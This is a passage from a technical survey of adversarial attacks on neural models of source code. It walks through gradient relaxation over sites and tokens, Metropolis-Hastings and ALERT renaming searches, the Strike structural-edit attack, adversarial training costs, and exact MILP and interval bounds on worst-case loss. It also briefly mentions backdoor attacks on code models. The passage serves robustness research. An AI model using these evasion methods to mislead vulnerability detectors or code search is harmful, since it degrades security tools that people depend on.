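Intermediate values produce a blend of tokens. If the number for `b` is 0.53 and its token vector is 0.7 `world` and 0.3 `hello`, the network receives 0.47 `b` + 0.37 `world` + 0.16 `hello` at positions 3 and 9. No source text can produce this input, but its loss still has a gradient.

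Let $G_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at position i. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = G_i \cdot (u_i - P_i), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = z_i\, G_i.$$

When $P_i$ and $u_i$ are both one-hot, the first expression is HotFlip's estimate of the effect of replacing the old token with the new one. A site therefore gains weight when its current candidate looks harmful. The second expression shows that a site's tokens improve at a rate proportional to the site's weight.

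Joint optimisation updates everything together. At each step it moves z and u along their gradients and then projects them back onto the allowed values, as the attack on images does with pixels. (Srikant and colleagues write the problem as minimising an attack loss, which amounts to the same thing with the sign reversed.)

### The projection

After a gradient step, the site weights may add up to more than the budget. The projection finds the nearest vector that respects it. If a is the vector after the step, the problem is

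$$\min_z\; \tfrac12 \sum_i (z_i - a_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le z_i \le 1,\;\; \sum_i z_i \le k.$$

Start by clipping each entry to the range from 0 to 1. If the clipped entries add up to k or less, they are the answer, because each is as close to $a_i$ as it can be. Otherwise the budget binds, and a Lagrange multiplier λ puts a price on using it:

$$\tfrac12 \sum_i (z_i - a_i)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_i z_i - k\Big).$$

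The entries no longer affect one another, so each can be solved separately. Setting the derivative for each to zero gives $z_i = a_i - \lambda$, so the projection subtracts the same amount from every site and again clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The total falls as λ grows, so bisection can find the right λ by halving an interval until the total is close enough to k. Twenty halvings shrink the interval by a factor of about a million.

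Suppose three sites have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 after a step and the budget is 1. The weights sum to 2.1, so the projection has to remove 1.1 in total. It subtracts about 0.367 from each weight, which leaves about (0.53, 0.43, 0.03). All three are still positive, so none needs clipping.

The entries of each token vector must sum to exactly 1, and the same derivation gives $u_{ij} = \max(0,\, a_{ij} - \lambda)$, where j is the token and λ may now be negative. For example, if three tokens have values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, subtracting an equal share of the excess from each would make the last one negative. The projection instead sets it to 0 and subtracts 0.15 from each of the others, which gives (0.55, 0.45, 0). No constraint links z to u or the token vectors of different positions, so each projection can be computed separately.

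Proposition 1 of the paper, which gives these solutions, appears to swap the constraints. It makes the entries of z add up to exactly 1 and limits the entries of each $u_i$ to a total of k. Under those constraints, the example above would give (0.53, 0.43, 0.03) even with a budget of 2, but the correct answer for that budget is about (0.87, 0.77, 0.37). The error is probably only in the text, because the measured attacks become much stronger as k increases.

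### Alternating between sites and tokens

Srikant and colleagues find that joint optimisation tends to get stuck at poor local optima. One possible cause is that z and u are multiplied together. Suppose the budget is 1, and the current token at site A looks harmful while the one at site B doesn't, although B has a far more harmful token that the search hasn't reached. The search shifts weight from B to A. Once B's weight is 0, the gradient for its tokens is also 0, so the search stops updating them and can't find the more harmful one.

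Alternating optimisation updates the site weights with the tokens fixed, then updates the tokens with the new weights fixed, and repeats. This doesn't remove the problem at site B, because the token gradient still contains the factor $z_i$. But in the experiments, alternating optimisation reaches its best result in about 3 rounds, while joint optimisation needs nearly 10.

A round of alternating optimisation takes twice as much computation as a round of joint optimisation, because it needs one gradient for the sites and another for the tokens. Three alternating rounds, with one step each for sites and tokens, therefore need 6 gradients, compared with 10 for ten joint rounds. The sketch method needs only one gradient per sketch.

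### Smoothing the loss

The loss can change sharply between neighbouring blends, which makes its gradient at a single point a poor guide. The remedy is to replace it with an average over random points nearby:

$$L_{\text{smooth}}(z,u) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi,\tau}\big[L(z + \mu\xi,\; u + \mu\tau)\big]$$

The vectors ξ and τ are random points in a ball of radius 1, and μ is 0.01. In practice, Srikant and colleagues draw ten samples and add noise only to u, where they find it helps most. For example, suppose one entry's gradient is −2 at one sampled point, in a narrow dip, and +1 at the other nine. The average is 0.7, so the search moves in the direction that raises the loss over most of the neighbourhood.

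"Randomized smoothing" is also the name of a method for certifying robustness, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and uses the vote to prove that small changes can't alter the answer. The smoothing here helps an attacker find a direction, without proving anything about the network.

It is unclear why such slight noise helps so much. With ten positions and 15,000 tokens, τ has 150,000 entries, so a typical entry of u changes by only about 0.00003. The paper shows a flatter loss surface for one sample program but doesn't compare different values of μ. Its formula for the ten-sample estimate also adds the losses without dividing by ten. If the implementation does the same, smoothing makes every gradient step about ten times as large, and some of the benefit may come from the larger steps.

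Smoothing also requires more computation, because each smoothed step computes a gradient for each of ten samples. Three rounds of alternating optimisation require 60 gradients if both kinds of step use smoothing, or 33 if only the token steps do. Joint optimisation requires 100.

### Rounding back to a program

When the search ends, z and u usually contain fractions, which the attacker must convert into a real program. One option is to keep only the entries above a threshold. Srikant and colleagues instead treat the fractions as probabilities and use them to sample the sites and tokens.

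If the search draws each of the three sites independently, using their weights of about 0.53, 0.43 and 0.03, it selects exactly one site about half the time. It selects none in 26% of draws, which leaves the program unchanged, and two or three in 25%, which exceeds the budget. The weights satisfy the budget only on average, so the search has to discard some draws and try again.

Rounding to real tokens can also undo the increase in loss. For example, a site might have two candidate tokens with one-dimensional embeddings −1 and 1, and the loss might be 1 − e², where e is the embedding the network receives. An equal blend gives e = 0 and the maximum loss of 1. Either token alone gives a loss of 0, so no real program reaches the maximum that the relaxed search found.

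If the loss were linear, this couldn't happen on average. Drawing tokens in proportion to their weights gives an average input equal to the blend, so the average loss would equal the blend's loss. Because the loss is curved, the average can be higher or lower. It is sensible to draw several programs and run the network on each, because the most damaging draw may be much worse than a typical one.

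The maximum of the relaxed problem is at least as high as the loss on the worst real program, since every real program is also an allowed blend. But gradient ascent may stop short of that maximum, so the value it reaches might not be an upper bound. A proven bound requires either the exact maximum or an estimate guaranteed not to fall below it.

### Success against ordinary networks

The experiments use seq2seq networks trained on about 150,000 Python programs or 700,000 Java programs. The attacks target the 2,800 Python and 2,300 Java functions whose names the networks predict perfectly. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, where the sketch baseline picks sites at random and fills them by gradient:

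| Search | Python, 1 site | Python, 5 sites | Java, 1 site | Java, 5 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sites and tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sketch baseline | 19.87 | 37.50 | 22.93 | 33.16 |
| Joint | 23.32 | 41.95 | 23.26 | 33.65 |
| Alternating | 23.16 | 43.53 | 25.95 | 33.41 |
| Joint, smoothed | 23.95 | 48.70 | 26.71 | 38.30 |
| Alternating, smoothed | 30.25 | 51.68 | 29.08 | 40.53 |

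Alternating optimisation with smoothing is the strongest attack in every column. For one site in Python, it beats the baseline by 10.4 points, a relative gain of 52%. Its success rate keeps rising with larger budgets, but more slowly, from about 50% at five sites to 60% at twenty.

These results support optimising the choice of site less strongly than they first appear to. On Python programs, alternating optimisation without smoothing adds 3.3 points to the baseline for one site and 6.0 for five. Smoothing adds another 7.1 and 8.2. In Java with five sites, where a good choice of sites should matter most, optimising them without smoothing adds only 0.3 points. Because the noise is added to u, smoothing may mainly improve the choice of tokens, and the baseline might also gain from it. The experiments don't test smoothing with randomly chosen sites, which would settle the question.

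The searches also use very different amounts of computation. With a budget of one site, an attacker could apply the gradient step at each site in turn and keep the worst result. For `foo`, this takes five gradients and five more runs of the network, far less than the 33 to 60 gradients of the smoothed search. The relaxation is easier to justify with larger budgets, because trying every choice of five sites out of twenty would mean testing 15,504 combinations.

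The baseline is also weaker than the original sketch attack. Ramakrishnan and colleagues try all eight transformation types and keep the one with the highest loss, while the version in these experiments changes one random site. On Python programs, the original lowers seq2seq's F1 from 34.3 to 22.0 (36%), while the baseline lowers it from 100 to 78.2 (22%). Part of that difference may come from the test programs, since names that a network predicts perfectly are probably harder to disrupt.

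Srikant and colleagues use six of the eight transformation types, leaving out loop unrolling and the try-catch block because they found that these two had a negligible effect. That fits the earlier results for unrolling, but in Java the try-catch block had done more damage to seq2seq than any other transformation.

They also tested how much the attack depends on particular edits. Without print statements, the strongest attack's success rate fell from 30.25% to 26.46% for one site but hardly changed for five. In another test, they trained a network on programs whose variables and parameters all had placeholder names. This gave no protection against the one-site attack, which succeeded about as often as before, at 31.4%. The network's F1 on unmodified programs was 30.9, compared with 33.7 for the ordinary network.

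### The zero for random replacement

Random changes had no effect in these experiments, but random filling hurt the networks in the sketch paper. There, on Python programs from the same source, one random change lowered seq2seq's F1 from 34.3 to 29.3, and five lowered it to 25.2.

Differences in method help explain the gap. The random attack of Ramakrishnan and colleagues is a small search, because it fills the sketches at random but keeps the variant with the highest loss, out of eight for a single change and ten for five changes. Srikant and colleagues, by contrast, choose the sites at random too. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also attack all the test programs, including many whose names the network predicts only partly and perhaps with little confidence.

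The two papers also use different main measures. Attack success counts only the correct tokens that the network loses, while F1 also falls when the network adds wrong ones. This difference can't explain the attack success of zero, because F1 also stayed at exactly 100 after the random changes.

The choice among variants cannot explain all of it either. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues applied one transformation type at a time with random tokens, there was no worst variant to select, yet inserting dead code still lowered seq2seq's F1 by 4.0 points in Java. The average loss over the six types that both papers use was 1.6 points. If random edits changed the prediction for even 1% of the 2,800 Python programs, we would expect about 28 cases. A result of exactly zero for both languages and both budgets may reflect an implementation detail, so it is not good evidence that random edits are harmless.

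### Training with the stronger search

A better maximiser should also make adversarial training more effective. To test this, Srikant and colleagues trained one network against the sketch baseline and another against alternating optimisation with smoothing. They then attacked each network at one site:

| Training | Sketch baseline attack | Alternating attack | Alternating, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
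| Ordinary | 19.87 | 23.16 | 30.25 |
| Against the sketch baseline | 17.99 | 18.87 | 19.11 |
| Against alternating, smoothed | 12.73 | 13.01 | 13.75 |

Training against the sketch baseline reduces the strongest attack's success rate from 30.25% to 19.11%, and training against the stronger search reduces it to 13.75%. The network trained against the stronger search also withstands the sketch baseline better than the network trained against that baseline, so its advantage isn't limited to the attack it saw in training.

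Oddly, training against the sketch baseline lowers that attack's success in the table by less than 2 points but lowers the success of the strongest attack, which was not used in training, by 11. Perhaps the training removes the few highly damaging combinations that only a careful search can find and leaves the ordinary weaknesses in place, but the experiments don't test this.

The comparison also doesn't give either trained network's F1 on unmodified programs, and a network could reduce the attack success rate while getting fewer names right on those programs. For training, Srikant and colleagues recommend one to three rounds of the smoothed search. With one round per program and up to 20 gradients per round, one pass over 150,000 programs would need up to 3 million gradients.

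### CLAWSAT

Jia, Srikant and colleagues (2022), in *CLAWSAT*, build on this work and do report both scores. They measure an attack's strength by its number of sites and use the same six transformations, but they return to choosing the sites at random and find the tokens with the gradient step from the sketch method. Their improvements come from how and when the attacked programs enter training.

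The method starts with contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to produce similar internal vectors for different versions of the same program and dissimilar vectors for different programs. An earlier system, ContraCode, makes the versions with random transformations. Jia and colleagues add an adversarial version, with tokens chosen to move the program's vector as far as possible from the original's. They call this stage CLAW. The inner maximisation uses the same kind of search as before, but it maximises the distance between vectors instead of the loss on a label.

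The network then learns a particular task through staggered adversarial training. In each epoch, it trains on all the unmodified programs. At the end of every τ-th epoch, a second pass through the batches generates attacks on each one and trains the network on the result. Ordinary adversarial training instead generates attacks at every batch. The best setting in the experiments was τ = 1, one round of attacks per epoch.

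For code summarisation in Python, with one attacked site, the F1 scores were:

| Pre-training | Training on the task | Unmodified | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 33.33 | 26.16 |
| None | Adversarial | 33.03 | 32.20 |
| ContraCode | Ordinary | 36.28 | 28.97 |
| ContraCode | Staggered | 41.01 | 39.80 |
| CLAW | Ordinary | 36.57 | 29.97 |
| CLAW | Adversarial | 32.97 | 32.65 |
| CLAW | Staggered | 42.12 | 40.70 |

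Most of the improvement comes from the staggered schedule. It raises ContraCode's score under attack by 10.8 points, and replacing ContraCode with CLAW then adds only 0.9. When Jia and colleagues freeze the pre-trained part of the network, adversarial pre-training has a clearer effect, raising the score under attack from 15.5 to 19.1. Further training seems to remove much of that benefit.

Some of the schedule's advantage may come from extra updates rather than timing. With τ = 1, the network makes two passes over the programs in every epoch, one unmodified and one attacked, so it gets twice as many updates as in ordinary training. The experiments don't include a network with ordinary training and the same number of updates. The gain in accuracy on unmodified programs is also much smaller in Java, where the full method scores 41.8 and ContraCode with ordinary training scores 41.4. Under attack,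 they score 38.8 and 33.0.

Renaming protects better than insertion. Networks trained on the task with only replacements scored about 40 under attack, while those trained with only inserted code scored about 35. Attacking more sites lowered the full method's score only slightly, from 40.7 with one site to 38.1 with five. But these attacks choose their sites at random, so the scores may overstate how well the network would withstand the search by Srikant and colleagues, which optimises the choice of sites.

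### Later uses of the relaxation

*Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (2023) applies the same joint formulation to two seq2seq-based models and studies whether the resulting programs also mislead large language models. Other work also uses gradients, but either does not choose which sites to change or does not convert the result back into a real program.

*Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension* (2022) describes SPACE, a training method that perturbs the embeddings directly and never rounds them. It takes only a few extra lines of code and lowered the success of ALERT, an attack that searches for natural-sounding names, by more than 10%. However, the perturbed embeddings needn't match any program, so some of the training may be wasted on inputs that no attacker can write. Changing one name to another also moves the embedding a long way, so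 small perturbations may not cover such changes.

*Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) uses a different relaxation, Gumbel-Softmax, to optimise several tokens jointly. Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise to each token's score and converts the scores into weights. Lowering the temperature brings the weights closer to a one-hot vector, so less is lost in rounding. The attack also adds a penalty to the loss when occurrences of the same variable receive different tokens. Using one shared token vector per variable would guarantee the consistency that this penalty only encourages.

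A simpler approach can still be very effective against current models. *Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) renames identifiers so that a search engine ranks irrelevant code highly for a chosen query. Like Lei and colleagues, it estimates the effect of changes with a first-order Taylor expansion, so the attack can choose each replacement separately. The joint search is worth the extra computation only to the extent that changes interact in ways this estimate misses.

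Wang and colleagues repeat the step five times with fresh gradients and keep the best version, or the original if nothing improves on it. This protects the attack from a bad single step, which can mislead the sketch method. The attack increased the similarity to the query for over 97% of examples on the small models that supplied the gradients. The altered code also misled larger models whose gradients the attacker couldn't see.

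## Sampling and heuristic search over whole programs

A search over whole programs edits the program, runs the network on the result and uses the output to decide what to try next. It can use any edit that gives a valid program, including inserting a statement, which a gradient can't guide. Because the attacker doesn't need the network's weights, researchers call this a black-box attack. They count the queries it makes, where a query is one run of the network. The drawback is that a query tests only one program, while a single gradient gives an estimate for all 15,000 tokens at a position.

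### Metropolis-Hastings renaming

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, search by taking a random walk through renamed versions of a program. Their Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM) adapts a classical algorithm for drawing samples from a probability distribution. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Pick at random one of the variables or functions that the program defines. Then draw a set of candidate names from the vocabulary, leaving out names the program already defines, and pick one of them at random.
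2. Rename every occurrence and run the network on the new program.
3. Accept or reject the new program. After a rejection, the walk stays where it was.

The acceptance rule uses p(x), the probability that the network gives to the correct answer for program x. If x is the current program and x′ the proposed one, the rule computes

$$\alpha = \frac{1 - p(x')}{1 - p(x)}$$

and accepts x′ with probability α, or with certainty if α is at least 1. Suppose earlier renamings have lowered p to 0.4 and the proposed name would raise it to 0.8. Then α = 0.2/0.6, or one third. The algorithm draws a random number between 0 and 1. If it draws 0.25, it accepts the new name, although this makes the network more confident in the correct answer. If it draws 0.5, it rejects the name. In the other direction, from 0.8 to 0.4, α is 3 and acceptance is certain.

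The walk can leave a local optimum because its acceptance rule allows steps that increase the network's confidence. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a literature review, instead describes the acceptance probability as proportional to the decrease in confidence, which would rule out those steps.

The printed pseudocode mistakenly uses the original program instead of the current one in the denominator of α. If p was 0.9 for the original program, α in the example becomes 0.2/0.1 = 2, and the algorithm always accepts the bad step.

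The walk stops after a fixed number of iterations. The pseudocode also takes as input the number of adversarial programs to find, but its loop never checks whether it has found that many. An attacker who needs only one can stop the first time the model gives a wrong answer.

In the long run, the walk should visit each program in proportion to 1 − p(x), which only weakly favors damaging programs. Suppose a variable has 15,000 possible names, one of which lowers p to 0.1 while the others leave it at 0.9. The walk would visit the damaging name nine times as often as any other name, but there are so many others that it would spend just 0.06% of its time on the damaging one. Raising α to the tenth power would keep the walk at the damaging name almost permanently once it arrived, but it wouldn't arrive any sooner because the proposals would still be random.

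Structural edits also complicate the acceptance rule. The full Metropolis-Hastings formula multiplies α by the probability of proposing the reverse edit, divided by the probability of proposing the edit itself. For renaming, the two probabilities are roughly equal and cancel. Suppose instead that the walk is at `foo` and proposes insertions and deletions equally often. With three gaps and ten strings, there are 30 possible print statements to insert, but after an insertion there is only one to delete, so α for the insertion must be multiplied by 30. Zhang and colleagues implement only renaming and suggest edits such as replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop as future work.

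MHM was tested on C and C++ programs from an online judge, where the network has to identify which of 104 programming problems a program solves. The test used 1,000 programs sampled from those that each network classified correctly. MHM found a renaming that caused a misclassification for 71.3% of them with an LSTM, and for 92.1% with ASTNN, a network that reads syntax trees. ASTNN was more accurate on unmodified programs, at 98.2% compared with 92.9% for the LSTM. In one case, renaming only the variable `sushu`, Chinese for "prime number", to `maxindex` changed the network's answer.

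Zhang and colleagues also ran a genetic attack designed for ordinary text. It misled the LSTM on 92.5% of the programs, but only 11.1% of the altered programs that did so were valid code, so its real success rate was 10.3%. The attack failed because it ignored the rules of the programming language, so this result is little evidence against genetic search in general.

### Greedy and evolutionary search

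*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduces ALERT, an attack that combines greedy and genetic search and makes only valid renamings. A pre-trained code model generates 60 replacements for each occurrence of a variable, and ALERT keeps the 30 closest to the original name in the model's embedding space. Four programmers rated how natural the results looked on a scale from 1 to 5. ALERT's names averaged close to 4, compared with about 2 for the original MHM's.

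The greedy stage is a simple form of hill climbing, a search that repeatedly moves to the best variant of the current program. ALERT first ranks the variables by importance. To do this, it replaces one occurrence of a variable at a time with an "unknown" token, measures how far the network's confidence falls, and adds up the drops for each variable. Starting with the most important variable, it tries all the candidate names, keeps the most damaging one and goes on to the next variable.

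The ranking can miss a variable whose occurrences are redundant. If the network can read the name `b` in `foo` from either of its two positions, hiding only one does not change the output, so `b` gets an importance of zero. Renaming both could still change the prediction.

If the greedy stage fails, ALERT starts a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of attacks, each a list of variables with their new names. The first population contains one attack per variable, which renames only that variable, using the greedy stage's choice. To make a new attack, the algorithm uses crossover with probability 0.7, joining the first part of one list to the rest of another. Otherwise it uses mutation, which gives one variable a random new name from its candidates. The most damaging attacks survive, and the population stays the same size.

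This can help in the earlier example with three filters, where greedy search picks `readWrite` and stops at 4 out of a possible 7. The genetic search starts with three separate attacks, which rename A to `read` (worth 2), B to `write` (worth 2) and C to `readWrite` (worth 4). Crossover combines the first two into an attack worth 4, which survives. If a mutation then renames C to `delete`, the total rises to 7.

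Yang and colleagues attacked CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two Transformers pre-trained on code. They let MHM choose from the same natural names as ALERT, so the comparison concerns the search and not the vocabulary. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified programs for which each search found a misleading variant:

| Task and network | MHM | Greedy stage only | Greedy, then genetic |
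|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability prediction, CodeBERT | 35.66 | 49.42 | 53.62 |
| Vulnerability prediction, GraphCodeBERT | 55.17 | 71.98 | 76.95 |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 20.05 | 23.20 | 27.79 |
| Clone detection, GraphCodeBERT | 3.42 | 6.75 | 7.96 |
| Authorship attribution, CodeBERT | 19.27 | 30.28 | 35.78 |
| Authorship attribution, GraphCodeBERT | 32.11 | 46.79 | 61.47 |

(In clone detection, the network decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing.)

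The greedy stage beats MHM in every row with 82.57% fewer queries. Adding the genetic stage reduces the saving to 49.62%, so the full attack uses almost three times as many queries as the greedy stage alone. The genetic stage raises the average success rate by 4.8 points for CodeBERT and 6.6 for GraphCodeBERT.

Its largest gain, 14.7 points, is for authorship attribution with GraphCodeBERT. The percentages for that task correspond to whole numbers out of 109 programs, so the gain is 16 programs. With CodeBERT, the gain on the same task is only six programs.

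A weak search can underestimate how often renaming misleads a model. In clone detection with GraphCodeBERT, MHM finds misleading renamings for 3.4% of programs. ALERT finds them for more than twice that share, using the same candidate names and fewer queries, and it may still miss some.

### Hill climbing with structural edits

*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds structural edits to this kind of search. In its system, Strike, a large language model rewrites small blocks of the program. The model may add statements that have no effect, express a loop or condition differently, or reorder statements that don't depend on one another. Strike discards rewrites that don't parse and keeps up to five per block, preferring those most similar to the original.

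The search then combines these rewrites step by step, starting with a batch of three candidates. If the best one lowers the network's confidence in the correct answer, it becomes the current program, and the next three candidates each add another rewrite to it. After two batches without an improvement, the batch size drops to two, then to one after two more, and the search stops if two batches of one also fail. When nothing helps, this takes 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 12 queries. Strike tries its three kinds of structural edit in turn, so it needs only about 36 queries to find that none of them works.

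Renaming comes last and takes far more queries. At each step, Strike tests all 30 candidate names for every variable it hasn't yet renamed, and makes the most damaging change. For a program with ten variables, the first step takes 300 queries, the second takes 270, and all ten steps together take 1,650. ALERT's greedy stage fixes the order of the variables in advance, so it tests only 300 names in total.

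Strike makes the best available renaming even when it doesn't help, and stops only after two such steps in a row. This lets it cross a small dip in the loss. But it never renames the same variable twice, so it would still fail in the example with three filters, where it couldn't change C to `delete` after renaming it `readWrite`.

The attacks targeted CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5. On clone detection, Strike succeeded for an average of 35.5% of the programs, compared with 17.9% for ALERT and 24.6% for CODA, which borrows both structure and names from programs with a different label. On code summarisation, where the models describe programs in English, Strike averaged 73.5% and ALERT 48.4%.

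The summarisation figures may overstate the damage. An attack counts as successful when the summary no longer shares any sequence of four words with the reference. Even without an attack, the networks' average BLEU-4 score, which measures this kind of overlap, is only about 19 to 20 out of 100. If a summary shares only one four-word sequence, changing a single word can remove it.

Strike's success rate on vulnerability detection is 98.5%, but the networks are right only about 64% of the time on unmodified programs, with only two possible answers. There is also some doubt about where the data came from. Duan and colleagues name the Juliet test suite as the source, but their dataset sizes and CodeBERT's accuracy of 63.76% are identical to those Yang and colleagues give for functions from two other projects, FFmpeg and Qemu.

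Letting a language model write the edits widens the search but weakens the guarantee that they preserve what the program does. Duan and colleagues don't claim that the rewritten programs are formally equivalent to the originals. Most of the programs are isolated fragments that can't run, so for clone detection and summarisation the evidence of equivalence comes from automatic checks, similarity scores and human judgement. Some of the successes could therefore come from edits that changed what the program does. In adversarial training, such an edit might teach the network a wrong answer.

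Strike uses a large language model as a tool for the attack, not as its target, so these success rates don't show how well large code models would withstand the same search. Hill climbing is also harder against models that return only text, without confidence scores. A slight fall in confidence shows that an edit is helping, but if the only output is text and it stays the same, there is no way to tell which edit came closest to changing it. Strike has this problem in summarisation, where its score changes only when the generated summary does.

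### What the queries cost in training

Attacking a few thousand test programs this way is feasible, but adversarial training on 150,000 programs for ten epochs requires 1.5 million searches. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report 18 milliseconds per evaluation for code2seq. At that speed, each additional query per search adds 7.5 hours to training.

None of the three papers gives the average number of queries per program as a plain figure, but their settings allow an estimate. The next table assumes a program with ten variables that each occur three times, 30 candidate names per variable, and a search that finds no wrong answer:

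| Search | Edits | Queries per program | Queries in training | Time at 18 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM, 100 iterations | Renaming | 100 to 3,000 | 0.15 to 4.5 billion | 31 to 938 days |
| ALERT, greedy stage | Renaming | 330 | 0.5 billion | 103 days |
| ALERT, both stages | Renaming | 3,530 | 5.3 billion | 3 years |
| Strike | Renaming and structural edits | about 600 to 1,700 | 0.9 to 2.5 billion | 6 to 17 months |

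The low end of the range for MHM assumes that it queries the network for one name per iteration, as in the pseudocode, and the high end assumes that it queries for all 30 candidates. Yang and colleagues write that each iteration takes many queries, which suggests the higher figure. They limited MHM to 100 iterations because, in a small trial, it had found over 95% of its successful attacks by then. ALERT's genetic stage tests 64 new attacks in each of 50 rounds, which accounts for 3,200 of its queries. The figures for Strike exclude the time the language model takes to generate the rewrites.

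Larger batches and more graphics cards would shorten all these times, and a larger network would lengthen them. For comparison, at the same source's speeds, using the gradient method to fill and evaluate eight sketches per program would take about a week for ten epochs.

Successful searches stop early, so the first epochs would take less compute than the table suggests. As the network becomes more robust, more searches fail and use their full budget.

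A search that stops at the first wrong answer can also miss the variant with the highest loss, which is the goal of the inner maximisation. With two possible answers, the search can stop when the probability of the correct one drops to 0.49, where the loss is 0.71. Another variant of the same program might lower that probability to 0.01, for a loss of 4.6. To look for that variant, the search would have to use its full budget on every program.

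Zhang and colleagues reduce computation by generating 2,000 adversarial programs in advance, adding them to the training data and training a new network from scratch. The search runs only once, but it finds the old network's weaknesses and does not test the new network during training.

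## Exact solutions and upper bounds on the worst case

Every search described so far returns a program and the network's loss on it. That loss is only a lower bound on the worst case, because an untested variant may cause a higher loss. A guarantee requires either the exact maximum or an upper bound, a number that the loss can't exceed for any allowed variant.

Suppose the highest loss a search finds is 0.4. The network's answer is correct whenever the loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), because the correct label then has more than half of the probability. An upper bound of 0.6 would prove that no allowed variant changes the answer. An upper bound of 2 would leave this open, because the worst loss could be anywhere between 0.4 and 2.

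### The search as an integer program

Bielik and Vechev use an integer program to make the program graph sparser, but an integer program can also solve the inner maximisation itself. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) do this for image classifiers with ReLU units in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. The illustration below adapts their encoding to programs, assuming a small ReLU network that reads a fixed number of positions and outputs one label.

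The binary variable $z_i$ is 1 if the attack changes site i, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 if it puts token j there. The constraints are

$$\sum_j y_{ij} = z_i \quad \text{for every site}, \qquad \sum_i z_i \le k,$$

so a changed site gets exactly one token and an unchanged site gets none. If $o_i$ is the embedding of the original token and $E_j$ that of token j, the network receives

$$x_i = (1 - z_i)\,o_i + \sum_j y_{ij} E_j$$

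at every position that belongs to site i. The relaxed formula of Srikant and colleagues multiplies two unknowns, $z_i$ and $u_i$. Here $y_{ij}$ takes the place of the product, so the input is linear in the unknowns. Both occurrences of `b` share the same variables, which rules out half a renaming. To stop `b` and `r` from both becoming `world`, it is enough to require that their two variables for `world` add up to at most 1.

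The network comes next. Suppose a ReLU unit has input s and output h. If s always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, Tjeng and colleagues describe the unit with one more binary variable, a, and four constraints:

$$h \ge s, \qquad h \ge 0, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le s - l\,(1-a).$$

When a = 0, the second and third constraints force h to be 0, and the first requires s ≤ 0. When a = 1, the first and fourth force h to equal s, and the second requires s ≥ 0. A unit whose input can't change sign needs no binary variable, because it either always outputs 0 or always outputs s.

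The cross-entropy loss isn't linear, so the solver instead maximises a margin, the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one. The network gives a wrong answer if any margin is above zero. With two labels, the variant with the largest margin also has the highest loss. The type-inference task has nine labels, so the solver can maximise the margin for each of the eight wrong labels in turn. If the largest margin it finds is m, the worst loss lies between log(1 + e^m) and log(1 + 8e^m).

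For `foo` with 15,000 tokens, there are 75,000 variables $y_{ij}$ and five variables $z_i$, or 75,005 in total before adding any for the network. This is far fewer than the 7.6 × 10^20 combinations they describe, but the number of variables is a poor guide to how long the solver will take.

The solver starts by letting every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1. The maximum of this easier problem is an upper bound on the margin. The solver then splits the problem in two by fixing one variable at 0 in one part and at 1 in the other. It computes an upper bound for each part and discards any part whose bound is no higher than the best margin among the programs already found, which is the lower bound. When the upper and lower bounds meet, the solution is exact. If time runs out first, the solver still has both bounds.

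The first upper bound can be useless. In the hand-made network that encodes 3-SAT, the solver can make each name half `Ti` and half `Fi`. Each of the three conditions in a clause then counts as 0.5, and their sum of 1.5 is enough for the network to treat the clause as satisfied. The bound on the margin is therefore 0.5 for every formula, even one that can't be satisfied. The solver has to fix variables to determine whether a formula can be satisfied, as we would expect for an NP-hard problem.

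### Where the exact encoding stops

The encoding is exact only for networks made of linear steps, ReLU and other piecewise-linear functions. An LSTM computes its gates with the sigmoid, a curved function, and multiplies them by values that also depend on the input. Attention multiplies vectors from different positions together, then converts the results into weights with exponentials. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) lists such interactions among the obstacles to certifying both kinds of network.

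A solver can approximate a network's curved functions with straight pieces and allow for the error, but it then finds an upper bound instead of the exact maximum. This applies to BiLSTMs, code2seq and gated graph networks. A graph convolutional network with ReLU units would fit the exact encoding if the attacker could only rename variables, because the graph's edges would stay fixed.

Experiments by Tjeng and colleagues show how much a gradient search can miss, even on images. On one MNIST network, with pixel changes of up to 0.4, projected gradient ascent caused failures on 39.22% of the digits. The exact figure was 48.98%, so the search missed about a fifth of the digits on which the network could fail. On another network of the same design, with changes of up to 0.1, the search found failures on 4.11% of the digits, and the exact figure was 4.38%.

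Solving time depended less on network size than on how many units could change sign. For two networks with 4,804 units each, solving took an average of 3.52 seconds per digit on the one with about 121 units that might change sign, and 135.74 seconds on the one with about 546.

Programs would probably be harder than images, because replacing a token moves the input much further than a small change to a pixel and could flip many more units. Even at 3.52 seconds per program, one pass over 150,000 training programs would take about six days. An exact solver therefore looks more useful for testing a maximiser on small cases than for training.

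### Interval bounds

Interval bounds are much faster to compute. The method replaces each input number with a range that contains all its possible values, then computes a range for every later number in the network. For example, adding [1, 2] to [10, 12] gives [11, 14]. For an increasing function such as ReLU or the sigmoid, applying the function to the two ends of the range gives the ends of the new range. The range of a product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of the ends, so the method also works for LSTM gates.

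The price is that the ranges include inputs that don't exist. Suppose a site has three candidate tokens with embeddings (1,0), (0,2) and (3,0), and the loss is

$$L = e_1 + 0.5\,e_2.$$

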